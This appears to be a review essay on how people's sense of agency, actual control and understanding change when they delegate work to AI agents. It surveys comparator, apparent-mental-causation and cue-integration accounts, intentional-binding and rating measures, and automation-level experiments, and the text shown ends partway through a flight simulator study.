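# The sense of agency when people delegate to AI systems, and what delegation does to their understanding

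## What the sense of agency is and how it arises

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People normally have it when they press a switch and see a lamp come on, but not when someone else pushes their finger onto the switch. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it mostly with small acts like these, such as a keypress that sets off a tone. Psychiatrists are interested in it because some people with schizophrenia report that an outside force moves their limbs. The subject has become practical now that people delegate work to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal the user has set. People may delegate the execution of a task, the decisions within it, or both. They still get an outcome, and often have to answer for it, but they do much less of the work that produces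 it.

Suppose an analyst at a city housing office gives an AI agent a file of rental records and asks whether rents have risen faster near the new tram line than elsewhere. The agent cleans the file, picks a statistical method, runs it, draws the charts and writes an eight-page report. She reads the report and signs it. The level of automation is how many steps of the task (detecting, deciding, implementing, engaging) the system performs, and in this case it is high. Human oversight is a person's work of monitoring, judging and, where needed, stopping or correcting an AI system. Almost all that remains of it here is the analyst's reading before she signs.

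Whether she is in charge of the report depends on what "in charge" means. Her felt control is how much she experiences or reports being in charge of the agent. Her actual control is how much the outcome would have differed if she had chosen differently. Her understanding is how well she can explain, predict and check what the agent does. Establishing her understanding requires a test, such as asking her before the next run which records the agent will throw out.

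Actual control can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

actual control = P(outcome if the user chooses A) − P(the same outcome if the user chooses B)

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent for a report based on a file with some incomplete records. Her control over whether the report leaves them out is the probability that it does so if she tells the agent to exclude them, minus the probability that it does so if she tells the agent to keep them. If the agent always follows her instructions, her control is 1 − 0 = 1. If it deletes incomplete records whatever she asks, her control is 1 − 1 = 0. When she asks for exclusion, both agents produce the same report, so she cannot tell from reading it which kind she has. This measure applies only to one outcome and one pair of choices, so she may have complete control over which district the report covers and none over how the agent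 cleans the data.

The feeling of agency, control and understanding can each be high while another is low. If the analyst writes two pages of careful instructions for the agent with the fixed routine, she will probably feel in charge, but she has no control over the cleaning and understands little of it because she does not know about the routine. If she overlooks a ticked box on the start screen that makes the agent adjust rents for inflation, the headline result depends on that box, but she does not feel that she has decided anything. A colleague who helped to write the cleaning routine can predict which records it will remove but lacks permission to change it. Someone can also switch between two settings and see the result change every time without knowing why.

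Adenuga and Dodge (2023) point out in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* that self-reports, such as questionnaires, measure only the agency users perceive, which is at best a proxy for the agency they have. They illustrate the gap between outcome and control with a cartoon contraption in which lifting a soup spoon sets off a chain of events that ends with a napkin swinging across the diner's chin. The chin ends up as clean as if the diner had wiped it by hand, but the diner can't choose the direction or length of the wipe. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, call illusions of control commonplace when people work with automated systems. They suggest that such illusions could help keep operators engaged, but grant that inducing them raises ethical questions.

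### Feeling and judgement

Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the experience of agency from the objective facts of who did what and from the judgements people form about it. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, explain the difference between experience and judgement in more detail. On their account, the feeling of agency is an automatic, non-conceptual registration of whether I am the one doing something. The judgement of agency is a belief about who did it, which builds on the feeling but also draws on context, background knowledge and social norms. For example, someone alone in a room who hears a glass fall may conclude that he knocked it over, even though he felt nothing.

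Researchers mostly measure judgements of agency with ratings and the feeling of agency with indirect measures, as *How aging shapes our sense of agency* describes. The best known indirect measure is intentional binding, the finding that people judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than comparable intervals without such an action. According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people rarely experience agency vividly and notice it mainly when it fails, as when an action does not unfold as they expected.

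By the time the housing analyst signs, the agent has long finished and she has little feeling of agency left. Her sense of agency is mainly a judgement based on what she knows about who asked for the work, who did it and whose name is on the cover. This matters when applying the comparator model, which researchers first developed for much quicker actions.

### The comparator model

The model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a motor system would be slow to respond to errors if it waited for feedback, so the brain predicts the results of its movements. When a person wants to turn on a light, an inverse model in the brain works out the movement that will reach the switch and issues the command. A copy of that command, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts what the person will see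 and feel. A comparator then compares this prediction with the actual sensations. If they match, the person experiences the event as self-caused, and the sense of agency weakens as the mismatch grows.

*The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) sets out two further comparisons in the same system. Comparing the desired state with the predicted one allows corrections before feedback arrives, and comparing the desired state with the actual one drives learning. Much of this happens outside awareness. Pacherie describes experiments by Marc Jeannerod and co-workers in which people drew a line towards a target without seeing their hand, while a computer bent the line on the screen to one side. People corrected accurately for bends of up to about 14 degrees, and believed that their hand had followed the path shown on the screen. They noticed a problem and started correcting on purpose only when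 the bend was larger.

The model does not easily explain why people sometimes feel agency without having moved. In one experiment that Synofzik and colleagues discuss, participants watched themselves in a mirror while a hidden person's hands gestured where their own would have been. Participants who heard each gesture announced beforehand reported a good deal of agency over it, even though they had issued no motor command and so had no efference copy from which to predict the movement. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, also see a mismatch between the model, which grew out of work on the sensations of one's own movements, and the standard experiments, which measure agency over events in the environment.

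Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, directly tested the central claim that the sense of agency depends on prediction. In two experiments with sixteen participants each, people flicked a pen across a tablet to hit a target on a screen, with their arm under a cloak and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. Participants rated their control over the colouring from 0 to 100. If agency depends on prediction, they should have felt more control when a bad stroke was followed by a truthful red than by a false green. Instead, ratings were high after green and low after red, and the stroke itself had little or no effect, even when it missed by 80 to 120 pixels. In every main comparison, the Bayes factor (the ratio by which data support one model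 over another) was above 10^90 in favour of the match with the goal over the match with the prediction.

That number could reflect the match between intention and outcome, or it could reflect people's liking for taking credit for success, since a hit is pleasant as well as intended. Schreiner and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the two explanations. They collected ratings, which are judgements, so the comparator may still explain the feeling of agency. But the result suggests that when someone judges whether she was in charge of a finished report, getting what she wanted will count for a great deal.

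### Apparent mental causation

The psychologist Daniel Wegner began with judgements of agency. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), he and Wheatley argue that people experience an act as willed when they interpret their own thought as its cause, whether or not it was. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain limb is about to move, and then seeing it move. If this happened again, the reader would begin to feel that they were moving the limb.

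The illusion of having caused an event depends on three conditions, which Wegner and Wheatley call priority, consistency and exclusivity. The thought has to come before the event at a suitable interval (priority), it has to fit what happens (consistency), and there must be no other obvious cause, such as another person (exclusivity). Wegner and Wheatley estimate the interval only loosely, at about 3 seconds if the inference works like perception and up to about 30 if it draws on short-term memory. A plan made days before contributes to the illusion only if it comes back to mind as the person acts.

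In their own experiment, 51 undergraduates each shared a computer mouse with an accomplice of the experimenters who posed as another participant. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about fifty small toys, stopped every half minute or so, and rated how far they had intended each stop. The student heard a word through headphones, such as "swan". On four trials, the accomplice followed secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular toy. Students who had heard that toy's name just before the stop tended to rate the stop as intended.

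People can also make the reverse error, attributing their own actions to someone else who could plausibly have caused them, and this bears more closely on delegation. Wegner and a colleague asked students to answer easy yes-or-no questions on behalf of a partner whose fingers rested on theirs, supposedly by sensing the partner's faint muscle movements. The partner could not hear the questions, so the answers were entirely the students' own. The students got 87 per cent right but still credited the partner with 37 per cent of the influence.

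Wegner's account relies too heavily on conscious thought to work as a general theory of the sense of agency. Synofzik and colleagues object that an inference made after the event comes too late to explain how people constantly distinguish sensations they produce themselves from those with outside causes. They note that crickets also do this, presumably without concepts. Pacherie adds that people readily regard impulsive and routine acts as their own even when no conscious thought preceded them. Both objections concern the feeling of agency, and Wegner's conditions remain a fair description of how people make judgments about agency.

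### Cue integration

Some findings fit neither account. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, cite a study of seven patients undergoing brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex strongly enough, patients reported that they had moved, although they had not. There was therefore no movement to compare with a prediction or match to a thought. Moore and Fletcher, like Synofzik and colleagues, propose that the brain estimates agency as it estimates the size or position of an object, by combining several imperfect cues and giving more weight to the reliable ones. These cues include motor predictions, what the person sees happen, what she was thinking of, and what others have told her.

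In the simplest version, borrowed from research on perception, the pooled estimate is a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

Here sᵢ is what cue i indicates and σᵢ² is its variance, a measure of how noisy it is. In an invented example, 1 stands for "I did this" and 0 for "I did not". A motor cue indicates 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and an outside cue indicates 0.3 with a variance of 0.04. The inverse variances are 100 and 25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Swapping the variances lowers the estimate to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, even though each cue still indicates the same value. Pooling is useful because the combined estimate has a variance of 1/125, or 0.008, which is lower than that of either cue alone.

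Moore and Fletcher prefer a Bayesian version, which adds the person's prior belief. If that belief is normally distributed, as the cues are, it is one more term in the sum. For example, suppose the person already believes that reports from this office are their work, and we give that belief an invented value of 0.9 with variance 0.01. Adding it would raise the 0.42 to about 0.63.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. In an experiment by Moore, Wegner and Patrick Haggard, hearing the outcome of a movement in advance shifted people's experience of agency, most strongly when the movement was not under their voluntary control, which is when the motor cue should count least. But Moore and Fletcher describe the support as indirect. None of the studies they cite varied the reliability of two agency cues independently, as perception researchers have done with vision and touch. Schreiner and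 colleagues raise a harder problem. If any cue that shows no effect may have been given zero weight, it is difficult to say what result would count against the theory.

### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

The explanation so far treats an action as one event with one outcome, which doesn't describe the work of producing a rent report. Pacherie's model covers longer tasks by distinguishing three levels of intention. A distal (distant) intention is a plan formed ahead of time and partly in the abstract, such as finding out how the tram line affected rents. A proximal (present) intention ties the plan to the current situation, such as sorting a particular table by postcode now. A motor intention specifies the finger movements. Each level passes its goal down to the next but stays active while the action lasts. Pacherie calls the kinds of control at these levels rational, situational and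 motor, respectively.

Rational control includes tracking control and collateral control. Tracking control means making sure each step has succeeded before starting the next, and revising the plan if it hasn't. Collateral control means watching for side effects, and changing course or giving up if they are bad enough. Neither requires visible activity. Pacherie borrows the philosopher Kevin Falvey's example of a man sitting on the couch with a newspaper who truthfully says he is making bread, because the dough is rising.

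The sense of being in control is a weighted result of comparisons at all the levels. These comparisons can disagree, as when a bad plan fails despite flawless execution or a good plan succeeds despite clumsy execution. Pacherie distinguishes the sense of being in control from the sense of having to exert control, meaning the effort of keeping an action on course against resistance. Effort is a sign that the action is not going quite as intended, but it also makes the person more aware of being engaged in it. An effortless action can therefore strengthen or weaken the sense of agency.

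### Keeping the goal and giving away the steps

The housing analyst has kept her distal intention but delegated nearly all the lower-level planning and control to the agent, and the accounts make different predictions about what she will feel.

On a strict reading of the comparator model, the analyst should feel agency over her typing and hardly any over the report, since no command from her brain produced the charts. Pacherie, however, suggests that plans have forward models too. If so, the analyst should feel in control when the agent's work turns out as she both wanted and expected. She has to be able to predict the result as well as want it. In Pacherie's example, a novice tennis player feels little control even when the ball lands where he hoped, because he could not predict that it would. The analyst's feeling of control would then be some evidence of her understanding. If Schreiner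 and colleagues are right, it is no evidence of understanding, because a report that meets her goal is enough to make her feel in control, even if she could not have foreseen any of the steps.

Wegner's conditions suggest that she will feel less in control, mainly because of exclusivity. Her thought came first and the report fits it, but the agent is an obvious alternative cause. If the agent works for forty minutes, the interval between her thought and the report is also far longer than 30 seconds, unless she has the goal in mind again when the report appears. So a fast, unobtrusive agent should leave her feeling more in control than a slow one that narrates its progress. A log of the agent's steps might well improve her understanding, but it should lower her felt control by keeping her aware of the agent as a rival cause. Pagliari and colleagues, by contrast, expect explanations of a system's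 decisions to raise the sense of agency.

According to cue integration, an analyst's sense of agency over a report she delegated depends on how the work is presented to her. Because the motor cue is nearly gone, she relies mainly on outside cues, such as the success of the report, the name on the cover and a message telling her that she is in charge. If the invented numbers are reversed, so that a noisy motor cue indicates 0.3 and a precise outside cue indicates 0.9, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78. A person got the same estimate earlier from a strong motor cue, so the rating alone would not show which of the two people had done the work. Moore and Fletcher interpret experiments on choice blindness in this way. Participants who receive something other than what they chose often accept it and give reasons for "their" choice. An analyst might similarly defend the agent's choice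 of method.

In Pacherie's model, the sense of control a person has when she delegates a task depends largely on what she can see while the work is being done. If she gets only the finished report, she can compare it with her goal, but she lacks the information needed for tracking and collateral control. She need not lose her sense of control just because she gives up the lower levels. *Embodied Cooperation to Promote Forgiving Interactions With Autonomous Machines* (Schofield, Battraw and colleagues, 2021) observes that people feel in full command of their limbs, although automatic loops outside awareness carry out the details of every movement. But an AI agent also makes decisions, such as which method to use and which records to drop, and the older research offers less guidance about these. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) argues that the field has concentrated on control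 over outcomes and, to a lesser extent, over bodily movements, and proposes adding a level for decisions.

Pacherie argues that the experience of agency is generally reliable, though not infallible, because the predictions that give rise to it are closely linked to those that steer the action. If they were usually wrong, people could not act successfully. This argument works for reaching and grasping, but not for steps that someone else's software performs. The analyst's predictions do not steer those steps, and a report can succeed however poor her predictions were. Also, none of the accounts makes felt control depend on the second term of the probability definition, the chance of the same outcome had she chosen otherwise. Wegner and Wheatley cite a 1965 study by Jenkins and Ward in which people believed more strongly that they were causing a success simply because successes became more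 frequent. If an agent produces a good report 95 times in 100 whatever the instructions, its user's actual control over whether the report is good is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, yet she sees a long run of successes that she may credit to herself. To discover that her instructions made no difference, she would have to run the task again with different ones.

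## How the feeling of control is measured

The accounts of agency differ on what the housing analyst will feel when the agent delivers her report, so choosing between them requires measuring that feeling. Psychologists measure it explicitly, by asking people to rate their control, or implicitly, through indirect measures such as intentional binding. The two kinds of measure often give different results, and psychologists dispute whether binding has much to do with agency.

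### Ratings and questionnaires

The simplest explicit measure is a single rating. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had 78 people press a key that set off a tone, then rate on a nine-point scale how confident they felt that their key presses had produced the tones. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) used a slider from 1 ("No Control") to 100 ("Full Control"). The first rating is about causing something and the second is about controlling it, so the answers can differ. The housing analyst may be certain that her request caused the report and still feel that she had little control over its contents.

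Ratings are easy to collect and address the experience directly, but they don't correspond neatly to actual control. In Dewey and Knoblich's study, every keypress produced its tone, so participants had complete control over whether it sounded. Their average rating was 7.0 out of 9 when the tone always followed after 50 milliseconds, but 5.9 when the delay varied between 200 and 1,200 milliseconds. In some trials of Le and colleagues' first experiment, participants had no control and only watched a circle stop growing by itself, yet they rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. Ratings are therefore informative mainly when compared with ratings the same people gave under different conditions.

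Asking people about their sense of agency can produce misleading answers. Haggard points out that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it, and that people rarely make such judgements outside law courts. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and that asking them to reflect on their agency might change the unreflective experience the researcher wanted to study. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* adds that hindsight may also distort their answers. This is a particular concern with delegated work, because an analyst who delegates a report usually knows whether it is any good before anyone asks how much control she had.

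Questionnaires measure the feeling of control with several items. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known one, which has 13 statements selected from a draft of 36. People rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "I am in full control of what I do", "My actions just happen without my intention" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me". The answers formed two groups, which Tapal and colleagues named positive and negative agency. The correlation between the two was only −0.39, so feeling in control is not simply the opposite of feeling helpless.

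The scale measures what people believe about themselves in general. When 91 of the original 236 students filled it in again two months later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.78 for positive agency and 0.74 for negative agency. That stability suits a measure of general beliefs, but it makes the scale a poor way to detect whether an afternoon with an AI agent changed someone's feeling of control. Positive agency also correlated at 0.49 with belief in free will, so a high score may partly reflect that belief.

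Researchers who want to know about one particular system have to rewrite the questionnaire items. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this for household robots in *Preserving Sense of Agency*. They asked 21 participants to imagine using each robot and answer six questions, about control, intention, the predictability of outcomes, free will, decision making and responsibility, then averaged the answers. The items were fairly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.85), but the average mixes felt control with self-reported understanding. Two people could therefore get the same score even if one felt more in control and the other found the robot more predictable.

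### The Libet clock

Researchers who measure intentional binding avoid these questions by asking participants only about time. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras first demonstrated intentional binding in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), using a version of the Libet clock. The clock is named after the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who had used a similar device to time people's conscious intentions.

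A participant watches a clock hand that takes 2.56 seconds to go round a dial. She presses a key whenever she likes. The hand runs on for another 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and stops, and she reports where it was when she pressed. In a separate block of trials she presses nothing, hears a tone at an unpredictable moment and reports where the hand was when it sounded. These two blocks measure how accurately she times each event on its own. In the remaining blocks each keypress sets off a tone 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of the press in one block and the time of the tone in another. To find how far pairing the events shifts the reported time of each, the researchers subtract her average error for the event alone from her average error for the same event in the pair.

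Haggard and colleagues tested nine people. When the keypress and the tone occurred separately, participants perceived the press 6 milliseconds late and the tone 15 milliseconds late. When the press caused the tone 250 milliseconds later, they perceived the press 21 milliseconds late and the tone 31 milliseconds early. The perceived time of the press had shifted 15 milliseconds towards the tone, and that of the tone 46 milliseconds towards the press, so the perceived interval between them was 61 milliseconds shorter.

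For comparison, Haggard and colleagues used magnetic pulses to the brain. A pulse over the motor cortex made the participant's hand twitch, and a pulse elsewhere produced only an audible click. The tone followed 250 milliseconds later in both cases. In the table, a plus sign in the two middle columns means the event seemed to happen later than when it occurred alone.

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Change in the interval |
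|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary keypress | +15 ms | −46 ms | −61 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | −27 ms | +31 ms | +58 ms |
| Click only | −7 ms | −8 ms | −1 ms |

Participants perceived the interval as shorter after a voluntary movement, longer after an involuntary one and almost unchanged after a click. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects.

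Their second experiment, with twelve new participants, found that the effect weakened as the delay between keypress and tone grew. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the keypress by 97 milliseconds at a 250-millisecond delay, 35 at 450 milliseconds and 11 at 650 milliseconds. When the delays varied unpredictably, it shifted by 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and did not shift towards the keypress at the longer ones.

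### Interval estimation

The other method has no clock. A participant presses a key, something happens after a short delay, and she estimates the delay in milliseconds. In a common variant she reproduces it by holding down a key for as long as it seemed to last. The score is simple:

score = judged interval − actual interval

Suppose the actual delay is 500 milliseconds. A participant judges it to be 440 after her own keypress, so her score is 440 − 500 = −60. She judges it to be 530 after watching the same sequence without acting, so her score is +30. The binding effect is the difference between the two scores, −60 − 30 = −90 milliseconds. The −60 means little by itself because people misjudge short intervals whether or not they have acted. Some researchers divide the judged delay by the actual delay instead of subtracting, which gives 440/500 = 0.88 for the keypress and 530/500 = 1.06 for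 watching. A lower ratio means stronger binding.

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, compare the two methods. The clock shows whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome has shifted, but it is slow and doesn't suit visually demanding tasks. Interval estimation gives only the total shift, but it is faster and works with more complex tasks, so it is attractive for studying how people use computers. The clock may be more reliable, according to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study*.

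The methods also give different results at longer delays. With the clock, binding fades within a second. With interval reproduction, Dewey and Knoblich found more binding at 1,200 milliseconds than at 200, and they cite reports of it at delays of up to 4 seconds. Ratings of agency usually fall as the delay grows. So if a computer takes longer to respond, a researcher using interval estimates may find stronger binding while users say they feel less in control.

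### Does binding depend on intention?

Unlike someone who only watches, a person who presses a key intends the press, but she also moves, feels her finger move, knows when the first event is coming and has good reason to think that it caused the second. Any of these differences could make the interval between the two events seem shorter.

The involuntary twitch was a poor control for the same reason, since a twitch from a magnetic pulse is sudden as well as unintended. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that people's inferences about cause and effect explain the stretched interval after a twitch more easily than the lack of an intention does. In 2015, Buehner repeated the original study with a machine that moved the key and the participant's finger. The interval shrank even though the movement was involuntary, but it shrank less than after a voluntary press.

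*No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023; published in a psychology journal in 2024) describes this experiment and a more damaging one by Kirsch and colleagues from 2019. When Kirsch's team used the clock and made involuntary movements as predictable in time as voluntary ones, the difference in binding disappeared.

Kong and colleagues then ran a similar test with interval estimates. Participants either pressed a key themselves, had a gloved experimenter push their finger down on it, or heard a tone instead. A cross disappeared from the screen shortly before each event, so participants knew roughly when to expect it. Another tone followed after 150, 450 or 750 milliseconds. The 43 participants judged the interval to be 287 milliseconds on average after their own press, 303 after the experimenter's push and 336 after a tone. Another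 experiment tested 43 people in virtual reality, with a light bulb instead of the final tone. The average estimates were 245 milliseconds after a press, 238 after a push and 274 when the bulb lit up by itself.

Moving a finger shortened the perceived interval, but it made little or no difference whether participants moved it themselves or had it moved for them. Kong and colleagues count a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence for an effect and one below a third as evidence against it. The factor for a difference between pressing and being pushed was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the bulb, which counts against intentional binding.

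The strength of this evidence depends on how large an effect one expected. Kong and colleagues based their expectation on the largest effect in an earlier study, 122.5 milliseconds. They calculated that the bulb experiment would have been inconclusive if they had expected an effect below 57 milliseconds. Their results are good evidence against a large effect of intention, but a small one could still exist.

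In *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment*, Cao attributes the shifts in reported times to where on the clock dial people direct their attention. If attention moves along the dial when one event follows another, people will report a different position for the hand even if the event seems to happen at the same time as before. A computer model based on a measure of attention reproduced the binding effect.

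### The defenders' reply

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, re-examined an earlier virtual reality study in which watching a virtual hand press a button produced as much binding as pressing it. They suspected that mixing short and long delays had hidden a difference, because people who are unsure of an interval tend to guess near the average, so they grouped trials with the same delay together. Their 26 participants judged the delay to be 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button, 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it and 308 when the button moved by itself. The Bayes factor for the difference between pressing and watching the hand was above 3,000. Real presses also produced stronger binding when Wiesing and Zimmermann mixed the delays again, so mixing can't fully explain the earlier result.

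These results are strong, but they don't separate intention from movement, which Kong and colleagues found is enough to shorten the interval. The people who watched the virtual hand kept their own hands still, so pressing differed from watching in both movement and intention. The same problem applies to *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, which reports that children and adults both show some binding when they watch someone else act and more when they act themselves. The paper concludes that causality produces the effect and intention adds to it. That may be right, but movement could also explain the additional binding.

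The defenders' best evidence may be an older experiment by Nolden and colleagues, which Kong and colleagues also describe. It compared voluntary keypresses with equally predictable passive ones, and found binding at a delay of 600 milliseconds but not at 250. However, the passive presses came from a key popping up under the finger, which feels different from pushing a key down.

Citing earlier work, Le and colleagues argue that binding is still a valid marker of implicit agency in voluntary actions, provided that researchers keep the causal link between action and outcome the same. A study could then compare two situations in which the participant presses the same key and gets the same result. Both situations would involve intention and movement, so those could not explain a difference in binding. Attention could still vary between the situations, so the difference might not reflect agency,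 but this is a much fairer test than comparing acting with watching.

### Whether the measures agree

Even if intention affects binding, binding may not measure the experience that people report. Dewey and Knoblich tested whether people who showed more binding also gave higher ratings, and found little or no relationship. The correlations between binding and the ratings from the same task were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, none of them statistically significant. Binding at one delay did correlate with binding at the others, at between 0.41 and 0.72, so the task was measuring something consistent. Binding also didn't correlate significantly with sensory attenuation, another implicit measure, which is based on the finding that people judge tones they produce themselves to be quieter than identical tones from a computer.

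Dewey and Knoblich caution that participants could hardly doubt that their key presses caused the tones, so they may not have needed to consult any subtle feeling before giving a rating. They add that the clock method might have given a different result. But *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* also reports no significant correlation between implicit and explicit agency.

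Binding looks even weaker as a measure of one person's sense of agency. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, reports that the group averages in two datasets were as expected, but that 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other had a shift in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome. Researchers could use binding to compare conditions across a group, but not to tell whether the housing analyst feels in charge.

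Defenders answer that the measures should disagree because feeling and judgement are different things, and two studies offer some support. Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, found that the two diverged in a task where actions only sometimes produced their outcomes. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, varied how reliably a virtual hand had previously followed people's movements. This earlier experience could affect ratings and binding differently, depending on how abruptly the reliability changed, and they concluded that the two measures draw on different information.

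This defence can accommodate any result. Researchers can treat agreement between binding and ratings as support for using binding to measure agency, and can explain disagreement by saying that binding measures the feeling of agency while ratings measure the judgement. To show that binding measures the feeling, and not just something other than the judgement, they would need an independent sign of the feeling, and they don't have an agreed one.

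### When an artificial partner can step in

Le and colleagues collected both measures on the same trials, in a task with a simple form of delegation. Online participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red before anyone had stopped it. They played some blocks alone and others with a partner called Bobby, which appeared as a smiling face and could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that acted on 30 per cent of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80 per cent of its maximum size. In a third type of block, participants just watched the circle stop.

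When a participant stopped the circle, a tone sounded, and the circle turned green 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds later. She reproduced that interval by holding down the space bar and then rated her control over the outcome. Le and colleagues analysed only the trials on which participants had acted themselves, except in the blocks where participants only watched.

In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, the average rating of control fell from 68.7 when people played alone to 63.5 when they played with Bobby. The ratio of judged to actual interval also fell, from 0.98 to 0.91, which means binding became stronger. The ratio was 1.10 when they watched. So people reported less control when they played with Bobby, while the implicit measure indicated more agency.

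The second experiment had slightly longer delays and an extra condition in which Bobby watched but couldn't act. The analysis included 102 people. Ratings averaged 71.6 when people were alone, 69.7 when Bobby could only watch and 62.0 when Bobby could act. The corresponding ratios were 0.89, 0.87 and 0.84.

The fall in ratings is well supported, with a Bayes factor above 1,000 over both experiments. Having Bobby only watch did not significantly change ratings. The change in binding is much less certain, with a combined Bayes factor of only 3. Le and colleagues conclude that the change in binding also depended on Bobby being able to act, but their data don't establish this, because binding with Bobby watching fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

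Le and colleagues propose that the partner affects two processes. While the circle grows, participants have to consider whether Bobby will act, which complicates their decision and makes them feel less responsible for the result. But they can also leave the job to Bobby, and earlier studies found that having more choice strengthens binding. Le and colleagues also suggest that the brain may mark its own actions more strongly when someone else could have performed them. They had made no prediction about binding beforehand, so these explanations still need testing. *Social agency*, a conference talk about four studies in which people believed they were interacting with another person, reported changes in explicit but not implicit agency.

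The lower ratings may have been partly accurate. Le and colleagues stress that participants could always press the key, whoever else was playing, but control also depends on what would have happened if they hadn't pressed it. When a participant plays alone, the probability that the circle gets stopped is 1 if she presses in time and 0 if she doesn't, so her control over whether it gets stopped is 1. With Bobby it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because Bobby would have stopped the circle on 30 per cent of trials anyway. If the ratings did reflect this loss of control, binding moved in the opposite direction from what it was supposed to measure.

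Le and colleagues would have reported that an artificial partner weakens the sense of agency if they had collected only ratings, and that it strengthens it if they had measured only binding. Any study with just one of these measures therefore calls for caution, including a well-known flight simulator experiment on automation that relied on binding. A change in binding is evidence about how people perceive time around their actions, but it doesn't show that they would have reported a similar change in felt control.

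### An hour's work from one typed request

Binding experiments use a keypress and an effect that follows within about a second, or a few seconds at most. If the housing analyst types a request and gets her report an hour later, there is no short interval for her to misjudge. A researcher could measure binding between her pressing Enter and seeing a message that the agent has started. That might reveal something about her sense of agency over starting the agent, but not over the choice of method or the deleted records. Didion and colleagues cite a definition of agency in computer use that requires an intentional action with a motor target, and they note that it excludes many autonomous systems.

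Other researchers have looked for a signal they could follow throughout a task. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, reviewed 27 papers on agency and technologies that support thinking, and found a lack of objective measures. They object that scales and binding tasks sample only particular moments, so they miss changes in between. They propose using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. In data from 27 people playing a card game about risk, activity in two frequency bands, alpha and low beta, changed when the players believed that an AI system was assisting them. But this belief could also change how hard people concentrate, so EEG needs the same kind of validation that researchers have struggled to get for binding.

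Yang and colleagues, who chose a questionnaire for their own study, note that recent work has also questioned whether results from implicit measures predict outcomes for users.

For long delegated tasks, that leaves mainly ratings, perhaps alongside records of what people choose to hand over. Researchers can make ratings more informative by asking about parts of the job separately. The analyst might rate her control over which district the report covers at 9 out of 10 and her control over how the agent cleaned the data at 3. A single question would have produced a rating somewhere in between. She could give these ratings before she learns whether her manager likes the report, so that its success is less likely to affect them.

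## What happens to the feeling as automation takes over more steps

Most researchers on automation have asked whether a person's overall feeling of control falls as a system takes over more steps, rather than asking people to rate each part of a job separately. The feeling usually falls, but in some experiments a little help leaves it unchanged or even raises it.

### Four levels of autopilot

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, in a flight simulator. Each participant watched an aircraft follow a set path until another aircraft got in the way. To avoid it, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a button. A green light and a short sound confirmed that the heading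 was engaged. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

The system detected the conflict at all four levels of automation, and took over one more step at each level.

| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
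| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | System | System | Person |
| Full automatic control | System | System | System |

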